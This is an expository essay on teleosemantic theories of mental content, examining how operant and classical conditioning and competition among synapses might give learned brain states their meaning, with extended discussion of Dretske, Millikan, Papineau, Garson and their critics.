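# How learning, reinforcement and other selection processes give mental representations their content

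## Content, function and the problem of things evolution never met

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that explain what mental states are about by appeal to the functions of those states, or of the systems that make and use them. Most of its defenders explain these functions by a history of selection. The programme took shape in the mid-1980s, chiefly in the work of Ruth Millikan and David Papineau. Its standard examples come from evolution, such as a frog that detects flies or a monkey that calls out when it sees an eagle. But people and other animals also represent many things their ancestors never met, and much of that ability comes from learning. Teleosemanticists disagree about how learning could give a mental state its meaning, and whether learned meaning is the same sort of meaning as evolved meaning. Similar questions arise about cultural copying, deliberate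 design and the training of artificial neural networks.

### Content and error

The content of a mental state is what it represents. The belief that today is sunny has the content that today is sunny, so it is true on sunny days and on no others. The content determines these conditions, and today's weather determines whether they are met. If the belief were instead that today is hot, the same weather might make it false. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) describes content in terms of truth conditions, meaning that a representation divides the possible ways for the world to be into those that would make it true and those that would not. Maps and perceptions also have content in this sense, even when it is hard to put into words.

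An English sentence means what it does because speakers connect it with a certain thought. Thoughts cannot get their content the same way, because each would then need a further thought to interpret it, without end. Many philosophers have tried to stop this regress by appealing to consciousness, holding that a conscious experience of a tree represents a tree by its very nature. Papineau rejects this because he thinks states with the same conscious character could have represented something else or nothing. Teleosemanticists try to explain meaning using facts that don't themselves involve meaning.

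A theory of representation has to allow for misrepresentation, in which a state represents something that is not so. The crudest version of a causal theory leaves no room for this. It holds that a state represents that a cat is present if and only if every state of that type is caused by the presence of a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a small fox that causes Joan to believe, wrongly, that there is a cat. Since cats are then not the only causes of states of this type, the theory implies that her belief has the content *a cat or a small fox is present*. A small fox is present, so the belief comes out true. Any other mistake would disappear in the same way, because each new cause of the belief would be added to the things that make it true. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem.

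Something other than the actual causes of a call or a belief must set the standard by which it is correct. A state is an indicator if it reliably occurs when some condition holds. Fred Dretske, who built his own theory on indicators, pointed out that a state indicates a condition only when the condition does hold, so a state cannot indicate falsely. A state's content is also not simply its most common cause. Vervet monkeys have a distinct alarm call for eagles, and Papineau asks readers to suppose, without claiming it is true, that most of these calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. Evolution could well have favoured monkeys that call this readily, because looking up needlessly does little harm, while missing an eagle may be fatal. The call would still mean *eagle*, even though eagles caused only a minority of the calls.

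### Selected effects

Biologists already use standards of this kind when they distinguish what an organ does from what it is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a beating sound, but only the pumping is its function. On the selected-effects theory, a trait's proper function is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait is there. The philosopher Karen Neander defended this definition for biology in *Functions as Selected Effects*. Her fuller statement, from 1991, defines the proper function as what earlier items of the same type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and so caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the trait.

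A trait's effects can help explain why the trait exists now, because earlier instances of the trait had those effects. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of zebra stripes, which on the leading hypothesis deter biting flies. The stripes of earlier zebras deterred flies, so striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones, and this is part of the reason zebras have stripes now. The explanation doesn't require an effect to come before its cause.

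The same appeal to history explains how a trait can malfunction. A trait's function depends on its past, so it can keep that function even when its present condition prevents it from performing it. A damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives the examples of a diseased heart that cannot pump and a defective can opener that cannot open a can. She uses them against Robert Cummins, who holds that a part's function is what it can contribute to some larger system. On that account, a heart that can no longer pump no longer has the function of pumping, and clouds have the function of making rain within the water cycle, although clouds are not for anything. Millikan accepts an awkward consequence of her own account, which is that an exact double of a person, formed by accident from stray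 molecules, would have a heart with no function.

A trait can have a function that it rarely performs. Papineau notes that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, yet fertilisation is still their function. When Garson says that a trait is "supposed" to do something, he means only that it has a function it can fail to perform, which implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

### From failed functions to false representations

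To apply functions to representation, Millikan first distinguishes a representation's producer, the mechanism that makes it, from its consumer, the mechanism that acts on it. In the frog, the producer is the visual system. Certain fibres in the optic nerve, which Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues called "bug-perceivers" in the 1950s, become active when something small, dark and moving comes into view. The consumer is the set of motor mechanisms that respond to this activity by snapping out the tongue.

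Papineau gives a general recipe for reading off the content. Suppose that a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and that the biological purpose of the consumer is to achieve an end E. Then R represents the condition C under which B will bring about E. For the frog, R is the activity in the fibres, B is the snap of the tongue and E is a fed frog. A snap will feed the frog if there is food in front of it, so R represents that food is there. (Other teleosemanticists prefer *a fly* or *something small, dark and moving*, and so disagree with Papineau about which snaps are mistakes.)

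This account allows for error. When a small dark thing that is not food drifts past and the fibres fire, the state occurs without the condition it has the function of matching, so the frog misrepresents its surroundings. The state can fail to perform its function in this way even when the frog is perfectly healthy, because success also depends on the surroundings. In other cases the error comes from damage to the frog itself. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a relay structure in the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Joan's mistake fits the same pattern if her state has the function of adjusting her behaviour to cats. The fox then triggers the state in error, and seeing more foxes would not change what it represents.

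Critics including Tyler Burge and Alvin Plantinga object that evolution selects for practical success, regardless of truth. A thirsty monkey might set off for a stream that has dried up, come upon a pool halfway there, and quench its thirst despite its false belief. Papineau replies that the monkey was lucky, because its belief did not serve its own function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. The reply is good as far as it goes, but it depends on assigning each belief a quite specific function, and the more specific the function, the more we need to explain what sort of history could have produced it.

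### Traffic lights

Natural selection can plausibly supply that history for flies and eagles, and perhaps even for Joan's cats. In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau (2019) list some things for which it apparently cannot, including microwave ovens, traffic lights and television celebrities. Novel contents are contents about things like these, which played no part in the creature's evolution. The problem they pose for teleosemantics can be stated as four claims that cannot all be true.

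1. What a state represents depends on the functions of the state or of the systems that make and use it.
2. An item has a function only if natural selection, working over generations, favoured earlier items of its kind for the effect in question.
3. Natural selection never favoured anything for an effect that had to do with traffic lights.
4. People represent traffic lights.

The objection dates from the start of the programme. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, traces it from Dretske in 1986 through Kim Sterelny and Christopher Peacocke in the early 1990s to Garson's recent work. Peacocke's version covers much more than modern gadgets. Some contents concern the future or things that do not exist, neither of which can have affected anyone's survival. Quarks have affected every creature's survival, but because they are everywhere, no creature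 could have gained an advantage over its rivals by responding to them in particular.

Part of the problem can be solved because representations have parts. A creature that can represent several familiar things can combine those representations in ways that no ancestor did, much as a speaker can make a new sentence from old words. But combination only rearranges existing contents, and it is hard to see which inherited ones could combine to represent a microwave oven. The serious replies therefore revise one of the first two claims, since the facts about traffic lights are not in doubt.

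Most of them change the claim that functions require natural selection across generations. Dretske let functions arise through conditioning. Garson and Papineau hold that trial-and-error learning, and the competition among brain connections that underlies it, is also a selection process and creates functions as natural selection does. This view draws on Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, which defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Differential retention means that some items outlast their competitors because of their effects, without being copied. Millikan, supported by Roloff, keeps natural selection as the ultimate source of functions but denies that it must have favoured the very effect in question, because an evolved mechanism can pass a new and specific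 function on to what it produces. Nicholas Shea holds that a standard of success can also come from a system's past contributions to its own survival or from deliberate design. Bence Nanay goes furthest, holding that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, with no history of selection needed.

Others limit the claim that content depends on function. Sterelny and Neander have proposed two-tier views, on which selected functions determine the contents of basic perceptual states and some other principle extends the account to concepts. Garson and Papineau do not dismiss such views outright, but they would prefer a single principle if one can be found. Peacocke doubts that functions could account for the more sophisticated contents at all.

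### Two ways to learn

Much of the argument over learning concerns two simple forms of it. One is operant conditioning, in which behaviour becomes more or less frequent because of its consequences. Garson and Papineau imagine a rat in a place unlike any it has been in before, with edible red things and inedible blue things. The rat tries both. Eating the red things is rewarding and biting the blue ones is not, so the connection in its brain that leads from red things to feeding survives, while the one from blue things to feeding disappears. The rat still eats red things because of what eating them achieved before. This explanation has the same form as a selected-effects explanation, but it refers to the rat's own past instead of its ancestors'.

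In classical conditioning, by contrast, one stimulus comes to predict another regardless of what the animal does. When a dog repeatedly hears a bell before food arrives, neurons that respond to the bell and neurons that register food are active together, and the connections between them grow stronger. Garson and Papineau take the resulting connection to represent that food will follow the bell. This content is novel, because bells did not signal food to the dog's ancestors. But the connection formed because the bell and the food occurred together, not because some useful effect helped it outlast a rival. Garson and Papineau therefore do not call this selection. They instead use Millikan's idea that a product of learning can inherit its function from the evolved mechanism that made it. So even committed selectionists do not explain all learned content by selection within a lifetime.

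### Three questions about learned content

Dretske, Millikan, Papineau and Garson all think that learning can fix content, at least for simple states like the rat's, but they disagree on less basic questions.

It is unclear whether learning gives a state its function independently of natural selection, since the capacity for operant conditioning is itself a product of natural selection. The rat's new state may owe its function to what happened when the rat ate red things, or to the success of the conditioning mechanism in the rat's ancestors. Garson and Papineau raise this objection to their own view and concede that in all the familiar examples the learned trait has the same function on either account. If so, ordinary cases of learning cannot settle the question, and the evidence has to come from unusual ones, such as addictive drugs that reinforce behaviour in a way that was not selected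 for.

Neither of these settles whether learned content differs in kind from evolved content. Garson and Papineau think that innate and acquired connections represent in entirely analogous ways and differ only in the relevant history. They add that genes can gradually take over what earlier generations had to learn, because any gene that makes part of a useful skill innate makes the rest easier to acquire. If that happens, a connection with the same job may be learned in an early generation and innate in a later one, and it would be strange if its content changed in kind.

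Dretske, the main dissenter, argued in 1986 that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing could represent that thing determinately, and so misrepresent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems to leave innate senses unable to misrepresent anything. By 1988 he had apparently dropped the general requirement, but he still held that a state's content can explain what an animal does only if the animal has learned.

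## Dretske: reward recruits indicators and makes their meaning a cause of behaviour

Dretske insisted on learning because he had to show how the content of a belief could make a difference to what someone does. His book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) begins with him walking to the kitchen because he is thirsty and thinks there is still a beer in the fridge. But his legs also move because his muscles contract, and his muscles contract because nerves fire. If biologists can list every cause of the movement without mentioning what any of his thoughts are about, his reasons seem to have nothing left to explain. *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (Kim 1991) describes Dretske's starting point as the thesis, often associated with Donald Davidson, that reasons explain behaviour by causing it.

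### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske first separates behaviour from bodily movement. If an experimenter pushes a rat's paw down on a lever, the paw moves but the rat hasn't pressed anything. The rat presses the lever only when something inside it makes its paw move. Dretske therefore defines behaviour as a process in which an internal state, C, causes a movement, M. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, rejects the account as a whole but agrees that this distinction matters, because asking why my arm rose is different from asking why I raised it.

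A process like this has two sorts of cause. The triggering cause sets it off. The structuring cause is whatever made the system such that C leads to M rather than to some other movement or to nothing. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine a friend whose garage door opens when his house gets warm. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, and the strip closes a circuit that starts the motor. This explains what triggered the opening, but not why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door. The friend may have wanted to cool the house or let the dog out in warm weather, or he may have done it as a joke.

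Dretske proposes that content is a structuring cause. A neuroscientist can describe how light on a rat's retina leads to a movement of its paw, while the content of the rat's state explains why its brain has that pathway rather than another. The two explanations don't compete, because they answer different questions.

Ludwig doubts that this ends the competition, since a neuroscientist could also describe, cell by cell, how the pathway came to be there. In his 1991 replies to critics, Dretske acknowledged that he had not clearly separated two problems. The first is how reasons can still help explain behaviour once neuroscience has explained everything. The second is how meaning can affect behaviour when meaning depends on how a brain state relates to things outside the body. He agreed that his account should mainly address the second problem, which makes it less ambitious than the book suggests.

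### Indication

Dretske explains content in terms of indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his mature definition is that a state C indicates a condition F if F holds and the probability of F, given C and certain background conditions, is one. His 1981 definition also referred to what the receiver of a signal already knows. Dretske had to remove this because knowledge has content, which is what he wanted to explain.

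A probability of one is a demanding standard, and a state can usually meet it only because background conditions rule out so much. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, discusses Dretske's example of a doorbell. When Dretske's doorbell rings, it indicates that someone is at the door, because it would not be ringing otherwise. It would not indicate this in a neighbourhood where animals regularly press the buttons. Dretske accepts that many of the signs animals rely on are also reliable only in the animal's natural habitat or somewhere similar.

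Stich argues that habitats don't have sharp enough boundaries for this. He uses another of Dretske's examples, a bird that learns to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies. Viceroy butterflies look much the same, and Dretske and his critics treat them as harmless mimics. (Biologists have since reported that viceroys taste bad too, but the example still works if we assume they don't.) Suppose that viceroys are common at one end of a region, absent at the other, and steadily rarer in between. The bird's visual state indicates a monarch where there are no viceroys, but only a monarch or a viceroy where there are plenty. Stich sees no principled way to say where the first case ends and the second begins.

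Dretske could reply that most concepts have vague boundaries, and that a few unclear cases in the middle of the state don't affect the clear ones at each end. But the strict definition makes his theory fragile, because a few viceroys in the wrong place can change what an internal state indicates. Millikan's theory avoids the problem, since it requires only that a representation matched the world often enough in the past for its consumers to benefit. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails to produce representation, though he thinks parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

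Indication isn't yet content, because a state cannot indicate falsely. A state also tends to indicate many conditions at once. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate heavy rain that year. Dretske needs something that singles out one of these conditions and keeps it as the standard for correctness even when the state occurs without that condition, and he thinks learning does both.

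### How an indicator acquires a function

Suppose a bird lives where there are monarch butterflies but no viceroys, which look like monarchs. The bird has an internal state, C, that occurs when it sees a butterfly with the monarch's markings, so C indicates that a monarch is present (condition F). At first C does nothing to stop the bird from attacking. Then the bird eats a monarch, finds it disgusting, and soon turns away from butterflies that look like it. C now causes this movement, M.

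Many other states of the bird might have come to control this movement. C did because it is the state that occurs when a monarch is there, which is the only time turning away spares the bird a foul taste. Learning thus gives C control over M because of what C indicates, a process Dretske calls recruitment. According to Dretske, C thereby acquires the function of indicating F, and so comes to represent that a monarch is present.

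In Dretske's standard case, a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. Some state of the rat already indicates that the light is on, but at first this state has no influence on whether the rat presses the lever. Then the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. After this happens enough times, the state begins to cause pressing. It would not have come to cause pressing if the food had not depended on the light, so the fact that it indicates the light is part of the reason it now does.

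Misrepresentation becomes possible once C has its function. Suppose that a storm later carries a viceroy into the bird's valley. The bird sees it, C occurs, and the bird turns away from a perfectly good meal. C does not indicate a monarch on this occasion, because no monarch is there. But C still has the function of indicating one, since its function depends on what happened when the bird was learning. (Lockery and Stich dispute whether the function is really this specific.)

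Dretske counts a state like this as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief", borrowing Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong's idea that beliefs are "maps by means of which we steer". As Ludwig explains it, an animal has a basic desire for some result R if connections tend to form between its indicators and the movements that produce R. The rat's desire for food is its readiness to learn whatever brings food. Belief and desire together explain why C causes M, since the rat's desire makes food a reward and C gains control of M because of the information it carries.

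This account makes assumptions about the brain, which Lockery and Stich checked against the neuroscience of the time. Researchers knew little about how operant conditioning worked at the level of cells, so Lockery and Stich turned to classical conditioning in *Aplysia*, a marine mollusc. *Aplysia* withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, and withdraws it much harder after a shock to the tail. More than twenty sensory neurons respond to touch on the siphon, each to a particular region. When experimenters paired the activity of one of these neurons with a shock, the animal's response to that neuron grew stronger, while its response to an unpaired neuron did not. The change took place at the junction between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron.

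Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's simplified picture fits the biology well. They think it covers both kinds of conditioning, because in each case the indicator recruited is the one for the condition that accompanies the reinforcement. The training strengthened an existing connection, whereas Dretske's phrase about hooking C up to M might suggest a new one. Lockery and Stich think this makes no difference, as long as what the neuron indicates helps to explain why its connection grew stronger and another did not. However, the connection itself responds only to the timing of the neuron's activity. What the neuron indicates matters only indirectly, by explaining why that activity coincided with the shock, and Dretske's account requires this indirect influence to be enough to make meaning a cause of behaviour.

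### Why inherited behaviour is different

An inherited response can look like a learned one. Dretske discusses moths that turn or dive to escape when they hear a hunting bat. An internal state that indicates a bat causes the moth to move this way, and its ancestors survived because the same kind of state indicated bats to them. Dretske can agree with other teleosemanticists that the moth's state therefore has the function of indicating bats, but he denies that this function helps to explain why the moth dives.

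His reason is that the moth's genes built the connection. The moth would have developed the same wiring even if the state had stopped indicating bats during the moth's lifetime. What the state indicated to earlier moths explains why moths with this wiring are the ones around today, but in Dretske's view it does not explain why this moth has it.

Dretske took this point from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can, because it didn't teach any of them. On this view, natural selection is like the admission rule, and learning is like teaching a child to read.

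Lockery and Stich illustrate what learning can explain with a rat trained to press a lever when a light goes on and its identical twin, which does not press it. The twins share their genes and ancestors, so their evolutionary history cannot explain the difference. The trained rat's own history can, and what its internal state indicated during training is an essential part of that history. If Dretske is right, learned content helps to explain what an individual does, while evolved content helps to explain only which individuals exist.

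### Whether selection explains the traits of individuals

Neander rejected the claim that Dretske took from Sober, arguing that natural selection is cumulative. Complex traits evolve in steps, and when selection makes an early step common, there are many more individuals in which the next useful mutation could occur. Selection therefore affects which traits arise as well as which survive. The classroom example leaves this out, because its admission rule doesn't affect what later children can learn.

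Sober's claim is narrower than it first seems, though. In *What selection can and cannot explain*, Helgeson (2013) states it as the claim that selection cannot explain why an individual has the traits it does *rather than that same individual having different traits*. Helgeson uses this to answer Nanay, whose criticism of Sober, in Helgeson's view, does not address that claim. Neander's point faces a similar difficulty. Cumulative selection may explain why moths with a complicated escape response came to exist, but it is less clear that it explains why this particular moth has one rather than lacking it.

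An explanation of why an organism exists does not automatically explain its traits. Selection helps to explain why the moth exists, because it helped the moth's ancestors to reproduce, but it does not follow that selection helps to explain the moth's traits. Birch (2012) points out in *The negative view of natural selection* that if that inference were valid, he could explain his opposable thumb by the advantage that his ancestors got from having an appendix.

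Birch does not side with Sober, however. Denis Walsh and Joel Pust developed the strongest version of Sober's argument, which relies on the idea that an organism could not have had a different origin. If selection had favoured other moths, this moth's parents might never have existed, and then this moth would not have existed at all, rather than existing with different wiring. On this argument, selection therefore makes no difference to the traits of any particular moth. Birch replies that the argument uses a faulty test of when one fact is relevant to explaining another. He also finds it surprising that what biologists can explain by selection should depend on a metaphysical question about the identity of organisms.

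If Birch and Neander are right, the fact that a state indicated bats to ancestral moths can help explain why it makes this moth dive. Evolved content could then explain behaviour much as learned content does, and Dretske's sharp distinction between the two would disappear.

If Sober is right, Dretske still has a contrast between the bird and the moth. The bird is the same individual before and after it tastes a monarch, and if it had never eaten one, it would still be attacking them. This meets Sober's condition without any assumptions about whether organisms could have had other origins. But the contrast concerns how each connection came about. It doesn't show that the bird's state represents monarchs in a different sense than the moth's state represents bats, because on Dretske's own theory each state represents what it has the function of indicating.

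### Whether the content is the cause

Dretske also needs C's content to explain why C causes M in the learned case. Ludwig argues that it can't, because C has no content until it has the function of indicating F, and it doesn't have that function until learning has made it a cause of M. C came to cause M because it indicated F during training, before it represented anything.

Ludwig also puts the objection more formally. On Dretske's analysis, to say that C represents F is to say that C causes some movement because it indicated F. We can substitute this into the claim that C causes M because C represents F:

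*C causes M because (C causes some movement because it indicated F).*

Whatever explains why C causes the particular movement M must also explain why C causes some movement or other, so the part in brackets would have to explain this too. But the brackets already contain an explanation of it, namely that C indicated F. The further fact that this explanation is correct doesn't explain the movement a second time. Dretske could avoid this objection by saying that C represents whatever it once indicated, but then almost everything would represent something, since almost anything that lasts for a while has indicated something.

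Dretske answered an earlier version of this objection at a conference in 1991. He said that representational properties are still relevant to explaining behaviour because citing them identifies the properties that caused it. For example, if we say that someone's skin is red because it is sunburnt, we identify the sun as the cause, even though being *sunburn* is not what turned the skin red. In the same way, if we say that the bird turned away because it represented a monarch, we imply that its internal state gained its influence on behaviour by indicating monarchs.

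Ludwig finds this implausible and asks why we don't simply mention the past indication. One answer is that we rarely know the details of an animal's training, and a statement about content conveys the part that matters compactly. The reply therefore makes sense of how we talk, but it gives up the claim Dretske set out to establish, that meaning is itself a cause. It also works equally well for evolved content. Saying that the moth's state has the function of indicating bats refers to a past in which such states made moths dive because they indicated bats. Sober and Neander again disagree about whether that past explains anything about this moth.

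*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a complaint from other critics that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, when people wanted to know how content matters each time someone acts. The paper tries to repair the account by extending Dretske's metaphysics of behaviour to mental states themselves. Dretske can give a shorter answer using his own distinction: biology explains what happens on each occasion, and content explains the standing connection between state and movement. That answer works for the bird, which does the same thing whenever it sees those markings.

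Dretske's account works less well for people. Ludwig considers the belief that someone has insulted him. It might lead him to return the insult, start a fight, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. If learning recruited the belief because it led to one of these responses, that history does not explain why the belief now causes a different one. Dretske might say that learning recruits a state for a flexible role in the whole system. Ludwig replies that reinforcement depends only on stimuli that reach the body, such as tastes. He does not see how it could fit a state for a role that depends on its exact content and on the contents of many other states. This is a serious gap in the account, and conditioning alone seems unlikely to fill it.

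Ludwig also imagines a person who came into existence five minutes ago, fully formed. We would readily explain what she does by her reasons, although she has no history of learning. If five minutes seems too short for her to have thoughts at all, Ludwig allows thirty years, as long as she did not acquire her dispositions by recruitment. Some philosophers will say that the example assumes what it is supposed to prove. The five-minute version adds little to the case against Dretske in particular, because anyone who bases functions on history has to say something odd about people who come into existence by chance. The thirty-year version is a harder problem for him, because his view implies that even after decades of dealing with the world, a person's beliefs would not explain her actions unless the right kind of learning had taken place.

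### Innate perception

Dretske accepts that innate perceptual states have content. By 1995 he gave them what he called systemic functions, which natural selection fixes. De Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, gives the example of a state in the visual cortex that evolution selected because it carried information about the presence of red. Such a state can misrepresent without any learning, so Dretske no longer faces the objection to his 1986 view, though innate content still cannot explain innate behaviour.

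That leaves Dretske open to a criticism from Burge, who thinks we should attribute content to a state only when that helps explain something. Some bacteria use tiny internal magnets to swim away from oxygen. He thinks they are just responding to magnetic fields, and that saying they represent anything adds nothing. Burge reserves perception for animals that can keep track of a thing's size, colour or position while the stimulation reaching their senses changes. By his standard, if the content of the moth's state does not help explain what the moth does, we seem to have little reason to say that the state has content.

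De Sá Pereira accepts much of Burge's complaint about bacteria but argues that accuracy does matter to animals that really perceive. A tiger stalking a deer has to track the deer's position and size as the distance and light change. Tigers succeed in only about 20 per cent of their hunts and black-footed cats in about 60 per cent, but hardly any of these hunts would succeed if the hunter were wrong about where its prey was. If natural selection shaped these perceptual abilities, evolved content seems to help explain why hunts succeed.

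Dretske has a good answer for animals that learn how to use their senses. Evolution may have given the tiger a state that indicates the position of its prey, and practice may then recruit that state to guide stalking. The learned function would explain the tiger's behaviour, even though the state had content before the tiger learned anything. This doesn't help with the moth, or with a frog that snaps at flies, because their responses are innate too. So Dretske has to say that their perceptual content plays no part in explaining what they do.

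This has a strange consequence if, as Garson and Papineau suggest, genes can gradually take over what earlier generations had to learn. Suppose that some birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, and that after many generations their descendants hatch already avoiding them. The same kind of state still responds to monarchs and makes the birds turn away. Dretske can say that this state still represents monarchs, but he must also say that what it represents no longer helps to explain why these birds turn away.

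## Learning as a selection process in its own right

Dretske held that learning recruits an indicator to control behaviour, but he said little about how a brain might do this. Garson suggests that it happens through competition between synapses, the junctions at which one neuron acts on another. He concludes that some learning is itself a form of selection, a view Papineau shares. On this view, such learning gives brain states functions for the same reason that natural selection gives functions to hearts. Dretske, by contrast, thought learning could do something that natural selection could not.

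### From copied behaviour to surviving synapses

The psychologist B. F. Skinner compared operant conditioning with natural selection as early as 1953. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, describes how philosophers came to connect this comparison with functions. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing has a function if one of its past effects helps to explain why it is still there. Christopher Boorse replied with the example of a laboratory hose that leaks poisonous gas. Every scientist who tries to mend it passes out, so the leak persists because of its effect, but knocking out scientists is not its function. Neander in 1983 and Millikan in 1984 excluded such cases by requiring that a thing with a function was selected over alternatives, which the leak was not.

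Most philosophers who required selection were thinking of evolution, but Millikan also attributed functions to some learned behaviours, such as handshakes. A rewarded behaviour becomes more common than the alternatives, and she treated each new occurrence as a copy of earlier ones. Papineau suggested in the same year that beliefs might compete in a similar way, and that some might last because of their consequences. By 1995 he was applying the idea to the neural mechanisms behind beliefs.

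Garson thinks neither proposal works for synapses as it stands. Millikan's requires copying, and synapses don't copy themselves. Papineau's requires only that learning strengthened a mechanism because of its effects. But almost any synapse that is often active grows stronger as a result, so almost every synapse would have a function, and Boorse's problem would arise again.

Garson's generalised selected-effects theory avoids both problems. In his 2017 version, a trait gets its function from whatever it did that helped it out-reproduce or outlast its rivals in a population, so a synapse can have a function without making copies. The members of the population must also affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing.

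Garson mainly argues that the usual reasons for accepting the selected-effects theory apply just as well to synapses. The theory separates functions from lucky accidents, such as a nose's usefulness for holding up glasses. It also lets a function explain why a trait is there, and it allows for malfunction. Suppose that a synapse outlasted its rivals because it carried visual information. That effect explains why the synapse is there, its other effects are accidents, and the synapse could later lose the ability to carry that information. Anyone who accepts the theory for hearts for these reasons should therefore accept it for synapses too. Garson admits that someone could have a different reason, such as a belief that biologists simply mean "evolved by natural selection" when they talk about functions, and his argument would not persuade that person.

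### The rat's two synapses

Garson and Papineau apply this theory to the rat that learns to eat red things and ignore blue ones. One of its neurons, N1, tends to fire when the rat sees something red, and another, N2, when it sees something blue. N1 connects through synapse S1, and N2 through synapse S2, to a third neuron, NT, which causes the rat to feed whenever it fires. Only activity in S1 leads to food, so S1 survives and S2 disappears.

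The population here is just these two synapses. S1 outlasted S2 because it caused feeding that brought a reward, so its function is to cause feeding.

To get from this function to a content, Garson and Papineau point out that some functions are functions of doing something in particular circumstances. The pineal gland, for example, has the function of secreting melatonin when the light dims. From there they reason as Papineau does about the frog. The feeding that S1 causes is supposed to provide nutrition, and it will do so only if there is something edible in front of the rat. The activity of S1, which consists in the release of a chemical signal at the synapse, therefore represents that something edible is there. If the rat later bites a red plastic ball, it has misrepresented the ball as food. (Neander would say that S1 represents something red, but she agrees about how it got its function.)

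Real brains rarely depend on one synapse, but the same reasoning applies to a long chain of synapses or to a whole group. Suppose the sight of a dog activates many synapses at once, and the group that responds most vigorously outcompetes a weaker group and grows stronger. The winning group can then have a function as a unit. The rate of firing may matter too. If two neurons respond to the same thing and only the faster-firing one keeps its synapse, a burst of firing at the faster rate represents that thing.

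The rat in this example acquires a new representation, but it isn't clear that the representation has a new content. The rat's ancestors also represented edible things. Evolution had already made nutrition the goal of feeding, and the rat has learned a new sign that it can achieve this goal. A person could likewise learn that a red light is a sign of danger without representing traffic lights as such.

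For contents like these, Garson and Papineau turn to Millikan's later work on unitrackers, mechanisms whose function is to recognise the same thing when it turns up again. They imagine a man with a unitracker that responds to both cotton candy and fibreglass insulation, so that he takes them for the same stuff. He eats some cotton candy and concludes that the stuff is sweet. Later he eats some fibreglass and concludes that it is not. The contradiction leads him to drop the unitracker or split it in two. On this account, we keep a unitracker when the judgements we make with it continue to agree, because their agreement is a sign that it is tracking a single thing. A unitracker for traffic lights could survive in this way even if it never brought anyone food. Garson and Papineau offer this only as a sketch and do not commit themselves to Millikan's details, so their account of contents such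 as microwave ovens and traffic lights is less developed than their account of the rat.

### Evidence from the brain

Some of the best evidence that synapses compete comes from kittens. In a normal cat, about 80 per cent of the cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for their first few months, and found that most of these cells came to respond only to the other eye. Disuse alone could not explain this, because kittens that grew up in the dark kept roughly the normal proportion of cells that respond to both eyes. The active eye's connections must somehow have displaced those of the covered eye. Later work showed that nerve fibres serving a covered eye were already shorter and less branched within a week. The two eyes' fibres may compete for a growth factor that the target cells produce, since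 extra amounts of it prevent their connections from separating.

Muscles are an even clearer case. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, but two weeks later only one does.

Garson and Papineau use dopamine, a chemical that neurons use as a signal, to connect synapse selection with reward. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats given the means to stimulate certain regions of their own brains did so vigorously. More recent work has shown that stimulating dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain, is enough to produce this behaviour. A widely accepted hypothesis is that these neurons signal *unexpected* rewards. The dopamine they release reaches the nucleus accumbens, a region of the forebrain. Garson and Papineau consider it plausible, but not established, that the dopamine there strengthens whichever incoming synapses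 have just helped to produce the rewarded behaviour.

The two bodies of evidence support different parts of the theory. In the kittens, more active synapses displace less active ones, but reward plays no part. The dopamine research involves reward, but it provides much less evidence that one synapse disappears because another has survived. Garson and Papineau quote neuroscientists who describe a "competition" in the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, but inputs can compete to control what an animal does at a given moment without competing to survive. For the rat example to be realistic, reward and competition for survival must both occur at the same synapses.

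Some neuroscientists now dispute whether dopamine signals unexpected rewards. This is less of a problem for Garson and Papineau than it might seem, because they only need some signal that follows reward and favours certain synapses over others. It would help them more if the total strength of a neuron's inputs were found to stay constant, since strengthening S1 would then automatically weaken S2. Many computer models of the cortex include such a rule, but Garson points out that they do not show what in the brain would enforce it.

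Other neuroscientists, including Dale Purves, think that learning mostly builds connections as the brain needs them, with little elimination. They point out that the number of synapses in the human brain rises between birth and puberty, whereas selection might be expected to reduce it. Garson replies that selection involves repeated rounds of growth and elimination, so the total can still rise. Both sides accept that selection and building as needed occur, and disagree mainly about how common each is.

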